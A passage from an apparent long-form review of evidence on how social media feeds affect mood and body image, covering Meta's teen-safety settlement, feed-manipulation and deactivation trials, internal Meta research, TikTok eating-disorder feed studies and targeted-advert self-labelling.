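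The daily limit is stricter than the tool in Allcott and colleagues' trial, because a teenager can't loosen it alone. But it covers only Meta's apps, so someone who reaches two hours on Instagram can open TikTok. The settlement also leaves infinite scroll in place, as Jennifer King of Stanford University told Bansal and Hendrix. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, objected that the settlement relies too heavily on parents instead of changing the default algorithms.

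The court has approved the settlement, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Meta has four to six months to introduce most of the protections and a year to set up a system for estimating users' ages.

Individuals and school districts can still sue. More than 1,000 school-district cases were pending when Stocktonia covered the settlement, and one Kentucky district had recently settled with Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google for $27 million. Meta settled the second Los Angeles case during jury selection, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. That left Snap as the only defendant. Snap settled during the trial with two teenagers who blamed the app's design for their depression, anxiety and eating disorders, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2 November 2026).

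### Verdicts, settlements and causation

In a Californian civil case, at least nine of twelve jurors must find a claim more likely true than not. The defendant's conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, but it need not be the only cause or even the main one. The jury in K.G.M.'s case could therefore accept that other things had harmed her too and still find against the companies. The verdict concerns one person, and lawyers and judges don't pick test cases at random, so it doesn't show how often Instagram harms teenagers. It also doesn't show how much better off she would have been without autoplay.

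The Ninth Circuit's decision says even less about causation, because the companies' appeal concerned their immunity from being sued.

A settlement shows what a company will pay to avoid a trial. If Meta's lawyers saw a one-in-five chance of losing $85 billion at trial, paying $17 billion to settle would cost no more than the expected loss, even if they thought the claims were false. Nick Melvoin, a member of the Los Angeles school board, told Stocktonia that the design changes were an "implicit admission of addiction", but Meta denies the allegations. American rules of evidence also generally stop plaintiffs from using a settlement to prove the claim it resolved.

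Introducing the changes could produce better evidence than the trials did. If Meta introduced the two-hour limit for randomly chosen teenagers a few months before the rest, researchers could compare the groups' sleep, mood and use of other apps. The settlement gives an independent auditor access to Meta's raw data, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so the public is unlikely to see the data.

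## Effects on mood

A feed might change people's moods if they pick up the anger or cheerfulness of the posts they read. It might also affect mood by taking time from sleep, exercise or friends, or by leading people to compare their lives with those they see on the screen.

If the emotion in posts affects mood, changing which posts people see should change their mood even if they spend just as long on the app. If losing time to the app affects mood, quitting should help only people who spend the freed time on something better than another app. The effect of comparing oneself with others is harder to isolate because it depends on both who appears in the feed and how long people look at them. Its best-known form is dissatisfaction with one's body.

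### Emotional contagion on Facebook

Emotional contagion is the spread of a feeling from one person to another. In January 2012, Facebook tested whether this happens through a feed. Adam Kramer, a Facebook data scientist, and two academic colleagues altered the feeds of 689,003 people for a week without telling them. The software held back a share of friends' posts containing positive words for some users and negative words for others. Control groups lost a similar number of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in users' own posts.

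People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest difference was about one word in a thousand, or 0.02 standard deviations. An effect this small was detectable only because roughly 155,000 people in each group posted something.

Word counts measure what people express, which may differ from how they feel. Someone whose friends are posting about a funeral may hold back a joke without being any sadder. The experiment is good evidence that the tone of a feed affects the tone of its users' posts, but much weaker evidence that it affects their mood.

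Other researchers have looked for contagion without altering anybody's feed. Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, found that when rain made people's Facebook posts gloomier, their friends' posts in dry cities became gloomier too. For each person the rain affected directly, it changed the posts of one or two others. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, found that people on Twitter had usually seen about 4% more negative content than normal before they posted something negative. This result is easier to explain without contagion than the rain result, because the same bad news can make both a user and the people she follows post negatively. The rain didn't directly affect the friends in dry cities.

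The Facebook experiment caused a public outcry when the results came out in June 2014. Kramer's team had treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as consent, but Forbes reported that the policy had not mentioned research until four months after the experiment. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published the paper, added a note of concern stating that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects, but that its methods may not have fully respected informed consent or people's right to opt out. *The ethics and editorial challenges of internet-based research*, an editorial by journal editors, describes similar doubts about many other online studies, including whether they needed approval from an ethics committee.

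Some ethicists defended the experiment. Companies routinely alter feeds in A/B tests, and the bioethicist Michelle Meyer warned in *Nature* that punishing the company that published its results would lead others to do such research in secret.

### Re-ranking political posts

Researchers can avoid the consent problem, and do without the platform's help, by recruiting volunteers who install a browser extension that reorders their feeds. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did this with 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for political violence. Posts with at least four of these signs made up about a tenth of the average feed.

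After three days without changes, the extension pushed such posts far down some people's feeds for a week, and inserted extra ones into other people's. Control groups kept their normal feeds. Short surveys inside the feed asked people how angry, sad, calm or excited they felt, on a scale from 0 to 100. The team's earlier manuscript, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the results for emotions:

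| Compared with the control group | Anger | Sadness |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | −5.1 points | −3.7 points |
| More hostile posts | +5.1 points | +4.4 points |

Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt. In a survey after the experiment, the differences in anger and sadness were no longer detectable. That survey could have missed a small lasting effect, because it asked people to recall how often they had felt each emotion while reading social media over the past week and gave them only five answer options.

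This is much better evidence that a feed's content affects feelings than the Facebook experiment was, because people reported their emotions directly. It also fits the audit described earlier, in which Twitter's engagement ranking left readers angrier than the newest tweets did. But the volunteers' feeds already had to contain a fair amount of politics, and the experiment ran during an election summer.

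A larger trial found no effects on general well-being. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. One ranking promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from reliable sources. The trial ran for up to six months around the same election. Participants reported in surveys how often they had felt cheerful, calm, active and rested in the past two weeks.

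Averaged over the five rankings, well-being changed by −0.003 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to +0.03. The rankings also had no significant effect on responses to a weekly in-feed question about whether reading the platform that day had made people angry, sad or disgusted, though few people answered it. People with the new rankings reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 SD). This was mostly due to two rankings, one that added news and one that inserted posts challenging political stereotypes, perhaps because such material is less pleasant to read.

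The confidence interval makes a large benefit from these rankings unlikely, but participants had little exposure to them. The extension worked only on computers, where participants spent an average of about 8.5 minutes a day on the three services combined. Their phones still showed the normal feeds. The rankings also targeted political division, so they would have done little for someone whose low mood comes from seeing friends' holiday photographs.

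Neither trial tested what happens when a feed fills with posts about depression. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), a week-long audit of TikTok's recommendations, found that feeds quickly filled with mental-health videos for users who engaged with them. It made little difference whether the user had first searched for help or expressed distress. Users who searched for help and then engaged got more supportive videos, but also potentially harmful ones, including some about suicide and self-harm. Avoiding the subject greatly reduced such videos but did not remove them all. The audit shows that the people who might be most sensitive to sad content can receive far more of it than the average user. It did not measure anyone's mood, but an average over thousands of ordinary volunteers could easily hide an effect on these more sensitive people.

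### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

Deactivation experiments combine all three routes. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users about $100 to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day, and people said they spent more time offline, including with friends and family. Their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, but they knew less about the news.

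Two of those researchers then helped to lead a trial about twenty times as large, with Meta's cooperation. The trial, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. All were adults who used the app for at least 15 minutes a day. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and text, and Meta could not block publication.

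Every participant's account was deactivated on 23 September 2020. The comparison group, 73% of participants, received $25 and got their accounts back a week later, on 30 September. The others received $150 to stay off the app until 4 November. A survey then asked everyone how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. Because both groups left the app, the result measures the effect of five extra weeks away rather than the effect of leaving compared with never leaving.

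Because the comparison group also took a one-week break, all participants knew the study was about quitting. If that group had carried on as usual, only the quitters might have guessed what the researchers were looking for. But any lasting benefit from the first week would have raised the comparison group's mood too, making the difference between the groups look smaller. This probably matters little, because the survey's four-week period began on 7 October at the earliest, when the comparison group had been back for a week.

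| Effect of the longer break | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Overall emotional state | +0.060 SD | +0.041 SD |
| Happiness | +0.064 SD | +0.044 SD |
| Depression (improvement) | +0.039 SD | +0.026 SD |
| Anxiety (improvement) | +0.028 SD | +0.024 SD |
| Time on the app | −37 minutes a day | −20 minutes a day |
| Time on all phone apps | −9 minutes a day | No detectable change |

These improvements are small. Averaged over the three questions and both apps, they are equivalent to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". A review of 419 trials found that psychological treatments such as mindfulness and cognitive behavioural therapy raise well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average. Leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect and leaving Instagram about 15%, though quitting an app is free and doesn't require a therapist.

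The Instagram result is also less certain. On its own, it passes the usual test of statistical significance (p = 0.016), but the researchers had planned to examine 61 outcomes, most of them political. With that many, about three would pass by chance even if quitting had no effect. Of the two results, only the Facebook one remains significant after correction for this.

Facebook's effect was larger for people over 35 than for younger adults. Instagram's was largest for women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 SD, and less than half that for every other group. If 10% of young women have a mood low enough to worry a doctor, and all of them improved by 0.111 SD, the share would fall to about 8.2%. The researchers did not plan these comparisons in advance, and the difference between the four Instagram groups falls just short of significance (p = 0.062). The estimate for young women is still uncertain, but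 it is a good reason to run another trial.

Records of phone use help to separate the possible explanations for these effects. People who left Instagram spent all the freed time on other apps, so if their mood did improve, the cause can't have been less time on the phone. Something about Instagram must have been worse for them than TikTok, YouTube and the other apps they moved to. People who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of the freed time on other apps, so less time on the phone may explain part of Facebook's effect but probably not most of it. Politics doesn't seem to explain it either, since quitting did not help politically active people significantly more than others.

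None of this shows that ranking caused the harm. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) studied Facebook's spread across American colleges in 2004 and 2005, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Facebook had no news feed then, but students could look through one another's profiles, and the researchers think the most likely explanation is that students compared themselves unfavourably with others. An app can apparently lower mood without a recommender system, though a ranking that promotes enviable posts could make comparison worse.

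Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the 2020 trial. The trial excluded people who would not give up Instagram for $25 a week, and these people may get more from it, or depend on it more, than those who took part.

### Project Mercury

Meta had already run a smaller deactivation study, which became public in November 2025 through a court filing by American school districts suing Meta and other companies. According to Morris's *Allegations against Meta*, the filing says that the study, called Project Mercury, began in 2019 to examine how Meta's apps affect polarisation, news habits, well-being and daily social life. Carrier Management (2025) reports that Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

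The filing alleges that Meta then cancelled further work and dismissed the findings internally as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. One employee allegedly wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another compared staying silent to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. The school districts also say Meta told Congress that it could not measure whether its products harmed teenage girls.

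Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the filing relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". He has also argued that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it, which would be weak evidence about the effects of Facebook itself.

Stone's objection is reasonable, but it applies to nearly every deactivation study, including those that found no benefit. Reports of the filing give no sample size or effect size, so Project Mercury adds little to what the published trials show about mood. It matters more as evidence about Meta's conduct. If the allegations are true, the company shelved an unwelcome result that outside researchers could have checked. But in the same period it cooperated in the much larger trial, whose unwelcome results were published.

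### Why reviews of the same trials disagree

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have reached different conclusions about the effects of quitting or cutting down on social media. Petrova (2026), in *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*, describes one in *Scientific Reports* that combined ten studies with 4,674 people. It found that giving up social media completely had no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or satisfaction with life. Burnell and colleagues (2025) combined 32 trials, including some in which people only cut down, and found a small average improvement of about 0.17 standard deviations.

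These results conflict less than they seem to. A review of 4,674 people in two equal groups has a margin of error of about 0.06 SD either way, even if all its studies were perfectly alike, so a result of zero is compatible with the 0.060 SD that Allcott and colleagues found for Facebook. They also combined seven earlier experiments, each lasting at least a week, and got 0.11 SD. The individual results ranged from 0.02 SD in a study of 151 people to 0.47 SD in a study of 140, which suggests that one small trial can show little.

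Cutting down may also work better than quitting, because people keep the useful parts. UBC Psychology's *How to reduce social media stress by leaning in* describes a trial led by Amori Mikami, in which some young people quit social media and others learned to use it more deliberately, for example by muting accounts that made them envious. Both groups improved. Quitting helped mainly with anxiety and depression, while more deliberate use helped with loneliness. If leaving an app makes people less anxious but more isolated, a single well-being score could show almost no change.

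The length of the trials also matters. Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who blames social media for much of the decline in teenagers' mental health, and his colleague Zach Rausch reanalysed a 2024 review by Christopher Ferguson, which had found an average effect close to zero. They argued that Ferguson had mixed very short trials with longer ones. People who give up a habit may feel worse for a few days, so a two-day trial could measure withdrawal and miss a later benefit. A short trial could also overstate the benefit, since the pleasure of a fresh start may wear off.

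Participants' expectations are a problem for everyone in this dispute. People who quit Instagram for a study know they have quit, and many have heard that quitting is good for them. They may report feeling better because they expect to or because they think the researchers want them to. Re-ranking trials are much less exposed to this problem. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

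Studies without a comparison group are the least able to separate the effect of a break from recovery that would have happened without it. *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (2025), which attracted wide news coverage, followed 295 people aged 18 to 24 who chose to take a week's break from social media. The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025) reports that their use fell from just under two hours a day to half an hour, and that their symptoms of anxiety, depression and insomnia eased. But people are more likely to volunteer for a break when they feel bad, and many would have felt better a week later anyway.

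### When everyone else stays online

In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) argues that even perfect versions of these trials would not test the claim that social media made a generation of teenagers unhappy. The trials measure what happens when one long-standing user quits for a few weeks while her friends stay online, whereas the claim is about nearly all teenagers joining and staying for years.

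Trials in which people quit social media alone can understate its harm to mood. Suppose social media lowers a girl's mood by 5 points out of 100. Her own use accounts for 2 points and her classmates' use for the other 3, because they are gloomier, meet in person less often and show her posts on their phones. If she alone quits, she gains 2 points but may lose 1 because she misses the group chat. If the whole school quits, everyone gains 5. A trial of people who quit alone would then find a gain of 1 point, a fifth of the full harm.

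Joining a social media app may also do harm that lasts for some time after a person quits. For example, a girl who has spent two years comparing herself with others online may keep doing so for weeks after she deletes the app.

Bursztyn and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that students would pay for everyone on campus to leave TikTok supports the part of this argument about being left out. The rest is mostly untested. Felton claims only that small effects in individual trials are poor evidence against the larger effect, not that the larger effect exists. The small effects are not evidence for it either, and his argument would apply equally well if the true effect on a generation were tiny.

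A better test would randomly assign whole groups of friends or whole schools. Felton cites one such trial, by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani (2026), as suggestive evidence that each person benefits more when people quit together. It took place in Indonesia between November 2025 and January 2026. Yaputra (2026), in *Survey Reveals Impact of Social Media on Mental Health*, reports that Princeton University and the polling firm SMRC ran it with 1,502 social media users in 30 provincial capitals. SMRC's *media sosial berdampak buruk terhadap kesehatan mental* (2026) concludes that social media harms its users' mental health and that quitting restores it. The design doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because only about a third of the people around the main participants deactivated their accounts. The trial also covered only adults.

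### Evidence on teenagers

Most of the randomised trials have studied adults, although most of the public argument is about teenagers. One of the few with minors is a Danish trial by Schmidt-Persson and colleagues (2024), which covered 89 families with 181 children. Half the families handed in their smartphones and tablets for two weeks and limited leisure screen time to three hours a week per person. Their children's emotional and behavioural difficulties fell by 0.53 SD compared with the other families, a far larger effect than in any of the big adult trials. But these parents and children cut back on games and television as well as social media, and everyone knew which group they were in.

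Studies that follow young people over time have produced conflicting results on whether social media use worsens mood. Nagata and colleagues (2025) tracked 11,876 American children from the age of 9 or 10 for three years. When a child's social media use rose above its usual level, slightly more depressive symptoms followed a year later. More depressive symptoms did not lead to more use, which counts against the idea that unhappy children turn to their phones. Cheng and colleagues (2026) followed about 25,000 pupils in Greater Manchester, aged 11 to 14 at the start, and found no sign that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression later.

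Both studies are observational, so neither can settle the question. Allcott and colleagues compared their experimental results in adults with the estimates they would have got by simply following the same people over time. The observational estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign.

A trial in Bradford, England, should provide better evidence. The researchers, who include Amy Orben of the University of Cambridge, announced in January 2026 that they would recruit about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 and limit social media for whole year groups at a time. Friends in the same year would cut down together, so the trial could detect benefits that a pupil who quit alone would miss. Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on major platforms since December 2025. Because the ban is nationwide, researchers there have no randomly chosen comparison group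 and must compare Australian teenagers with those elsewhere or with slightly older ones.

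## Effects on body image and self-image

Body image is how people see and feel about their own bodies. Young people who are dissatisfied with their bodies are more likely to develop an eating disorder such as anorexia. Part of the dissatisfaction comes from social comparison. People judge their looks partly against other people's, and they tend to feel less satisfied after comparing themselves with somebody better-looking. Feeds offer many such comparisons because people post their most flattering pictures.

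A recommender system can worsen body image if it treats lingering on a post as a sign of interest. It then shows more idealised bodies and dieting videos to the people who linger on them longest, who are often the people most troubled by them. Recommendations and adverts may also affect self-image more directly, because people can treat them as evidence of what kind of person they are.

### When a pause means distress

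Suppose two girls both say they don't want dieting videos, and both watch other videos for 10 seconds on average. One is content with her body and watches dieting videos for an average of 5 seconds, while the other worries about her weight and watches them for 15. Dieting videos start at 5% of both feeds, and the software divides each feed by viewing time, as in the earlier bicycle example. After five updates, dieting videos make up 0.2% of the contented girl's feed and 29% of the worried girl's. The European Commission's preliminary finding against TikTok in November 2026 concerned this kind of pattern.

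However, people who worry about their weight also look for such videos. The British charity Beat collected accounts from people with eating disorders, some of whom said that seeking out harmful content was a symptom of their illness. A search for dieting tips may therefore be as poor a guide to what someone would want on reflection as the time they spend looking at a video.

To show that a recommender system harmed a girl's body image, researchers would need evidence both that it gave her more of these videos than she had sought and that the extra videos made her feel worse. Most studies test only one of these claims.

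### Meta's surveys of teenagers

In 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported on internal Facebook research that Frances Haugen had disclosed. A slide from 2019 read: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The article, included in a hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2021), also quotes research from 2020, in which Facebook's researchers thought social comparison was worse on Instagram than on its rivals. They said that TikTok centres on performance and Snapchat's jokey filters keep attention on the face, while Instagram centres on bodies and lifestyles. The researchers also warned that Instagram's Explore page, where an algorithm picks the photos and videos, could lead users deep into harmful content.

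In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Raychoudhury (2021) replied for the company that the "one in three" figure covered only girls who had already reported body image problems. Of these girls, 45.5% said Instagram made no difference and 22% said it made them feel better, which leaves 32.5% who felt worse. On the other 11 issues in the survey, including loneliness, anxiety and eating problems, girls who had the problem were more likely to say Instagram helped than harmed. The research did not measure cause and effect, and some of it relied on only 40 teenagers.

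The figures are also imprecise. NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think* (2021) reports that the headline result came from 150 respondents. That gives a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points either way, so the gap between the 32.5% who felt worse and the 22% who felt better could be due to chance. Psychologist Candice Odgers told NPR that most teenagers say yes when asked if social media harms them, partly because they have heard so often that it does. Studies that compare their use with objective measures find little or no connection.

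Meta was right that the slide's wording was misleading, but the narrower figure is still a reason for concern because one would expect harm among girls who already dislike their bodies. Some of these girls blamed Instagram, though the survey doesn't establish that it was the cause. The questions also covered the whole app, so any harm could as easily have come from friends' photos as from recommendations.

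In a later study, Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year, then sampled by hand the posts they saw on Instagram over three months. Reuters revealed the study in October 2025, in a report carried by Deccan Chronicle as *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*. Among the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, 10.5% of the posts they saw were "eating disorder adjacent", compared with 3.3% among the other teenagers. These posts prominently displayed chests, buttocks or thighs, passed judgement on body types, or dealt with disordered eating or negative body image.

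Meta's researchers wrote that they could not tell whether the posts or the unhappiness came first, since unhappy teenagers might be seeking out these posts. The way they sorted the teenagers makes this harder to tell, because a girl whose feed happened to contain more of these posts had more occasions to feel bad after using Instagram and so was more likely to be among the 223.

Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, thought it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. She pointed out that much of what people see comes from the feed rather than from searches. This makes it less likely that searching explains the whole gap, but the feed also depends on whom people follow and what they like. Vulnerable teenagers saw more of this content, but the study doesn't show whether they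 sought it or whether it made them feel worse.

Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the content the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers, because it had designed them to catch posts that broke its rules. Such content can be hard to recognise. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) gives the example of a video of an empty bowl with the caption "breakfast", a slow song about wanting a perfect body and the hashtag "#3D", which is code for "ED" (eating disorder). Each element is harmless alone, and banning the hashtag would also remove videos about three-dimensional modelling. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said that since July 2025 the company had halved the amount of age-restricted content teenagers saw on Instagram.

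### The feeds of people with eating disorders

Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, compared the feeds of 42 people with eating disorders, mostly anorexia, and 49 people without. Participants gave the researchers their own TikTok data, which covered 1.03 million videos over one month. The feeds of people with eating disorders contained more of all four types of video that the researchers looked for:

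| Type of video | Difference from people without eating disorders | Roughly how many times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| About appearance | +146% | 2.5 |
| Dieting | +335% | 4.4 |
| Exercise | +142% | 2.4 |
| Promoting eating disorders | +4,343% | 44 |

The last figure is so large partly because such videos are rare in other people's feeds. Participants received about 380 videos a day on average. If one in 10,000 of a healthy user's videos promoted eating disorders (a hypothetical rate), she would see about one a month, while a user with an eating disorder would see about 50.

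People with eating disorders were only slightly more likely to like dieting videos than people without them, but much more likely to be shown them. In their review *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026) take this as a sign that TikTok's software responds to passive signals such as watch time. The two groups spent about the same amount of time on TikTok, so longer use doesn't explain the difference. Those with eating disorders found it harder to stop watching and compared their looks with those of people on TikTok more often (by 0.86 SD).

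This is good evidence that a real feed delivers more of this content to people who are vulnerable to it. It doesn't show that TikTok caused anyone's eating disorder, because these participants already had one. They may also have searched for dieting videos or followed people who post them, which a comparison of likes would not reveal.

Other studies suggest that users both search for this content and are shown it without asking. *AutoLike* (2025) cites a survey by Pruccoli and colleagues of 78 young patients at an Italian eating-disorder centre. Of these patients, 43% said TikTok had shown them unsolicited content presenting eating disorders as a lifestyle choice, and 59% said TikTok had lowered their self-esteem. According to the 2026 review, patients who reported lower self-esteem were more likely to have searched for content about dieting and recovery.

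Searches for help can lead to harmful content too. For *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 British people aged 18 to 25 with experience of disordered eating. Some described recovery videos giving way to more harmful ones, and others had watched harmful videos out of what the researchers call "morbid curiosity". Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* describes interviews with 31 British adults who had current or past eating disorders. They had looked for recovery content on social media and found some, but were also drawn into repeated weight-loss and beauty posts. Interviewees can describe how they experience a feed, but they can't see why the software chose a particular video.

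Studies that follow people over time could show whether the videos or the symptoms come first, but the 2026 review found few on TikTok. One followed 229 Belgian girls for about nine months and found no effect in either direction between TikTok use and body image, but it was far too small to rule one out. In another, which followed 252 female students for nine weeks, those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with videos about restrictive diets. This supports the idea that vulnerable users seek the content, though the analysis did not separate changes within each student from lasting differences between students.

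### Audits with invented teenagers

Researchers can keep a user's own illness out of the comparison by creating accounts for fictitious people. In late 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, published an audit of "looksmaxxing" on TikTok that used this method. In *‘Looksmaxxing,’ focused on optimizing male physical appearance, raises concerns*, Feldscher (2026) describes looksmaxxing as an extreme focus on appearance that influencers encourage among boys and young men.

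*TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos* (Faisal, 2026) reports that researchers set up six accounts for 13-year-old boys in the United States, Britain and Ireland. They paused on and liked videos about appearance, fitness and muscle building, and recorded 6,781 recommended posts. The Center for Countering Digital Harm's *Protect Kids from Online Harm* reports that one account received harmful looksmaxxing content within eight minutes. By the second hour, a quarter of recommended posts broke TikTok's rules. When the researchers simulated worsening body anxiety, recommendations about suicide and self-harm became 19 times as common.

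Audits of other platforms found similar content. OECD's *YouTube's AI Algorithm Continues to Recommend Harmful Eating Disorder Content to Teens* (2026) summarises one in which YouTube recommended videos promoting thinness and extreme calorie restriction to simulated teenagers. Accountable Tech's *Scary Feeds* tested five Instagram Teen Accounts, which have protective settings on by default. Instagram recommended content about body image or disordered eating to four of them.

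These audits show that the software will recommend such content after an account shows a little interest. They can't show harm, because no real boys used the accounts, and they don't show how often real boys behave like the test accounts. The looksmaxxing audit also combined pauses with likes, so it can't isolate the effect of pausing. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their results soon went out of date. It also notes that simulated behaviour is often unrealistic.

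### Trials that changed what people saw or how long they looked

In an experiment by Madison Blackburn and Rachel Hogg, young women watched TikTok videos for less than ten minutes. *TikToks—even neutral ones—harm women's body image* (2024) reports that their satisfaction with their bodies fell, and that it fell most after dieting videos. Since satisfaction also fell after neutral videos, part of the drop may have come from something else, such as answering questions about one's body twice. The difference between the groups is a better measure of what the dieting videos did. The experiment shows that dieting videos can cause harm in the short term, but because the researchers chose the videos, it doesn't show whether a recommender system would have picked them or whether the women would have sought them out.

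Thai, Davis and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Social Media Use Improves Appearance and Weight Esteem in Youth*, tested the effect of spending less time on social media. They studied 220 Canadian students aged 17 to 25 who had symptoms of anxiety or depression and used social media on their phones for at least two hours a day. For three weeks, a randomly chosen group was supposed to stay under an hour a day. Many went over the limit, but the group's average daily use still fell from 168 minutes to 78, while the control group's rose from 181 minutes to 189.

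| Average score, from 1 to 5 | Reduced use | Usual use |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance, before | 2.95 | 2.72 |
| Appearance, after | 3.15 | 2.76 |
| Weight, before | 3.16 | 3.01 |
| Weight, after | 3.32 | 3.02 |

After subtracting the small changes in the control group, satisfaction with appearance rose by about 0.16 points (about 0.18 SD) and satisfaction with weight by about 0.15 points (about 0.14 SD). Thai and colleagues report larger effect sizes, 0.33 and 0.27, because they divided each gain by how much people's changes varied rather than by how much their scores varied. In their smaller pilot trial, satisfaction with appearance improved but satisfaction with weight did not.

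Random assignment makes this good evidence that heavy use of social media lowered these students' opinion of their bodies. The researchers didn't tell the students that the study was about mental health, so expectations were less likely to have affected the results. But the analysis left out 59 of the 279 people recruited, and the groups differed somewhat in satisfaction with their appearance at the start. The trial changed how long people used whole apps, so it can't separate the effects of recommended posts from those of friends' photos. Students who spent less time on the apps probably also searched less for such content.

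Spending less time on social media reduces exposure to such content but doesn't target it. In Meta's 2025 study, the teenagers who felt bad about their bodies would have had to spend 69% less time on Instagram than the others to see as few body-focused posts. NEDA's *Social Media, Eating Disorders, and Self-Harm Risk*, a survey by an American eating-disorder charity, compared people who said social media had triggered eating-disorder thoughts or behaviour with those who said it hadn't. The two groups spent nearly the same amount of time online, but people in the first group were twice as likely to find body-focused content hard to avoid. They were also more than four times as likely to have joined a private group about dieting or extreme thinness, which suggests that some had sought the content as well.

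Another possibility is to train people to respond differently to such posts. Ladwig, Schönhals and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Negative Impact of Social Media on Body Image*, tested a four-week online course on 157 women with raised symptoms of eating disorders. The 2026 review cites the trial as a sign that brief training can help. However, only 84 of the women completed the course, and they may be the ones it suited.

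### Adverts as labels

If a woman sees an advert for hiking boots and thinks an advertiser chose it because of what she had been reading online, she may conclude that she is an outdoor sort of person. *An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) calls such an advert an "implied social label".

The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too* compares this to a classic experiment on charity, in which donors who were called charitable were more likely to donate again than donors who weren't. Here, the advert only implies the label.

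In four studies, Summers and colleagues found that when people recognised that an advertiser had inferred something about them from their online behaviour, they adjusted their view of themselves to match the advert. This change affected their intention to buy the product and other behaviour that fitted what the advert implied about them. Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* reports that, in one experiment, people felt more environmentally conscious after receiving a targeted advert for a "green" product. The effect occurred only when they knew the advert was based on their browsing history and the label it implied was plausibly connected to their past behaviour.

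Both conditions make sense if people treat the advert as evidence. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that she is an outdoor type. She believes that advertisers would show the boots to 60% of outdoor types and 20% of everyone else. If she sees the advert, she should raise her estimate to 75% (0.30 ÷ 0.40). If she believes that everybody sees the same advert, seeing it is no evidence about her, and her estimate should stay at 50%.

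But she may be overestimating how much the advertiser knows. If the software chose the advert because she read two articles about mountains, the advert only reflects something she already knew. It adds evidence only if the company has learned something more, such as that most people who read those articles go on to buy boots.

These studies are stronger evidence of cause than most research on body image, because they tested the effect of believing that an advert was targeted. They support the claim that targeting can change self-image, at least briefly, and the effect doesn't depend on vulnerable people having sought out the content. But the studies measured intentions to buy rather than purchases, and feeling more environmentally conscious after one advert doesn't establish a lasting change in identity. People may also welcome the label. The effect occurs only when people know about the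 targeting, which is a problem for rules that make companies disclose it.

### The feed as a mirror

A feed could work as a label in the same way, with hundreds of recommendations a day instead of one advert. In their 2026 review, Griffiths and colleagues quote a common remark among TikTok users: "my TikTok algorithm knows me better than I know myself". For *The Algorithmic Crystal* (2022), Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues interviewed TikTok users who saw their personalised feeds as many-sided, changing reflections of themselves.

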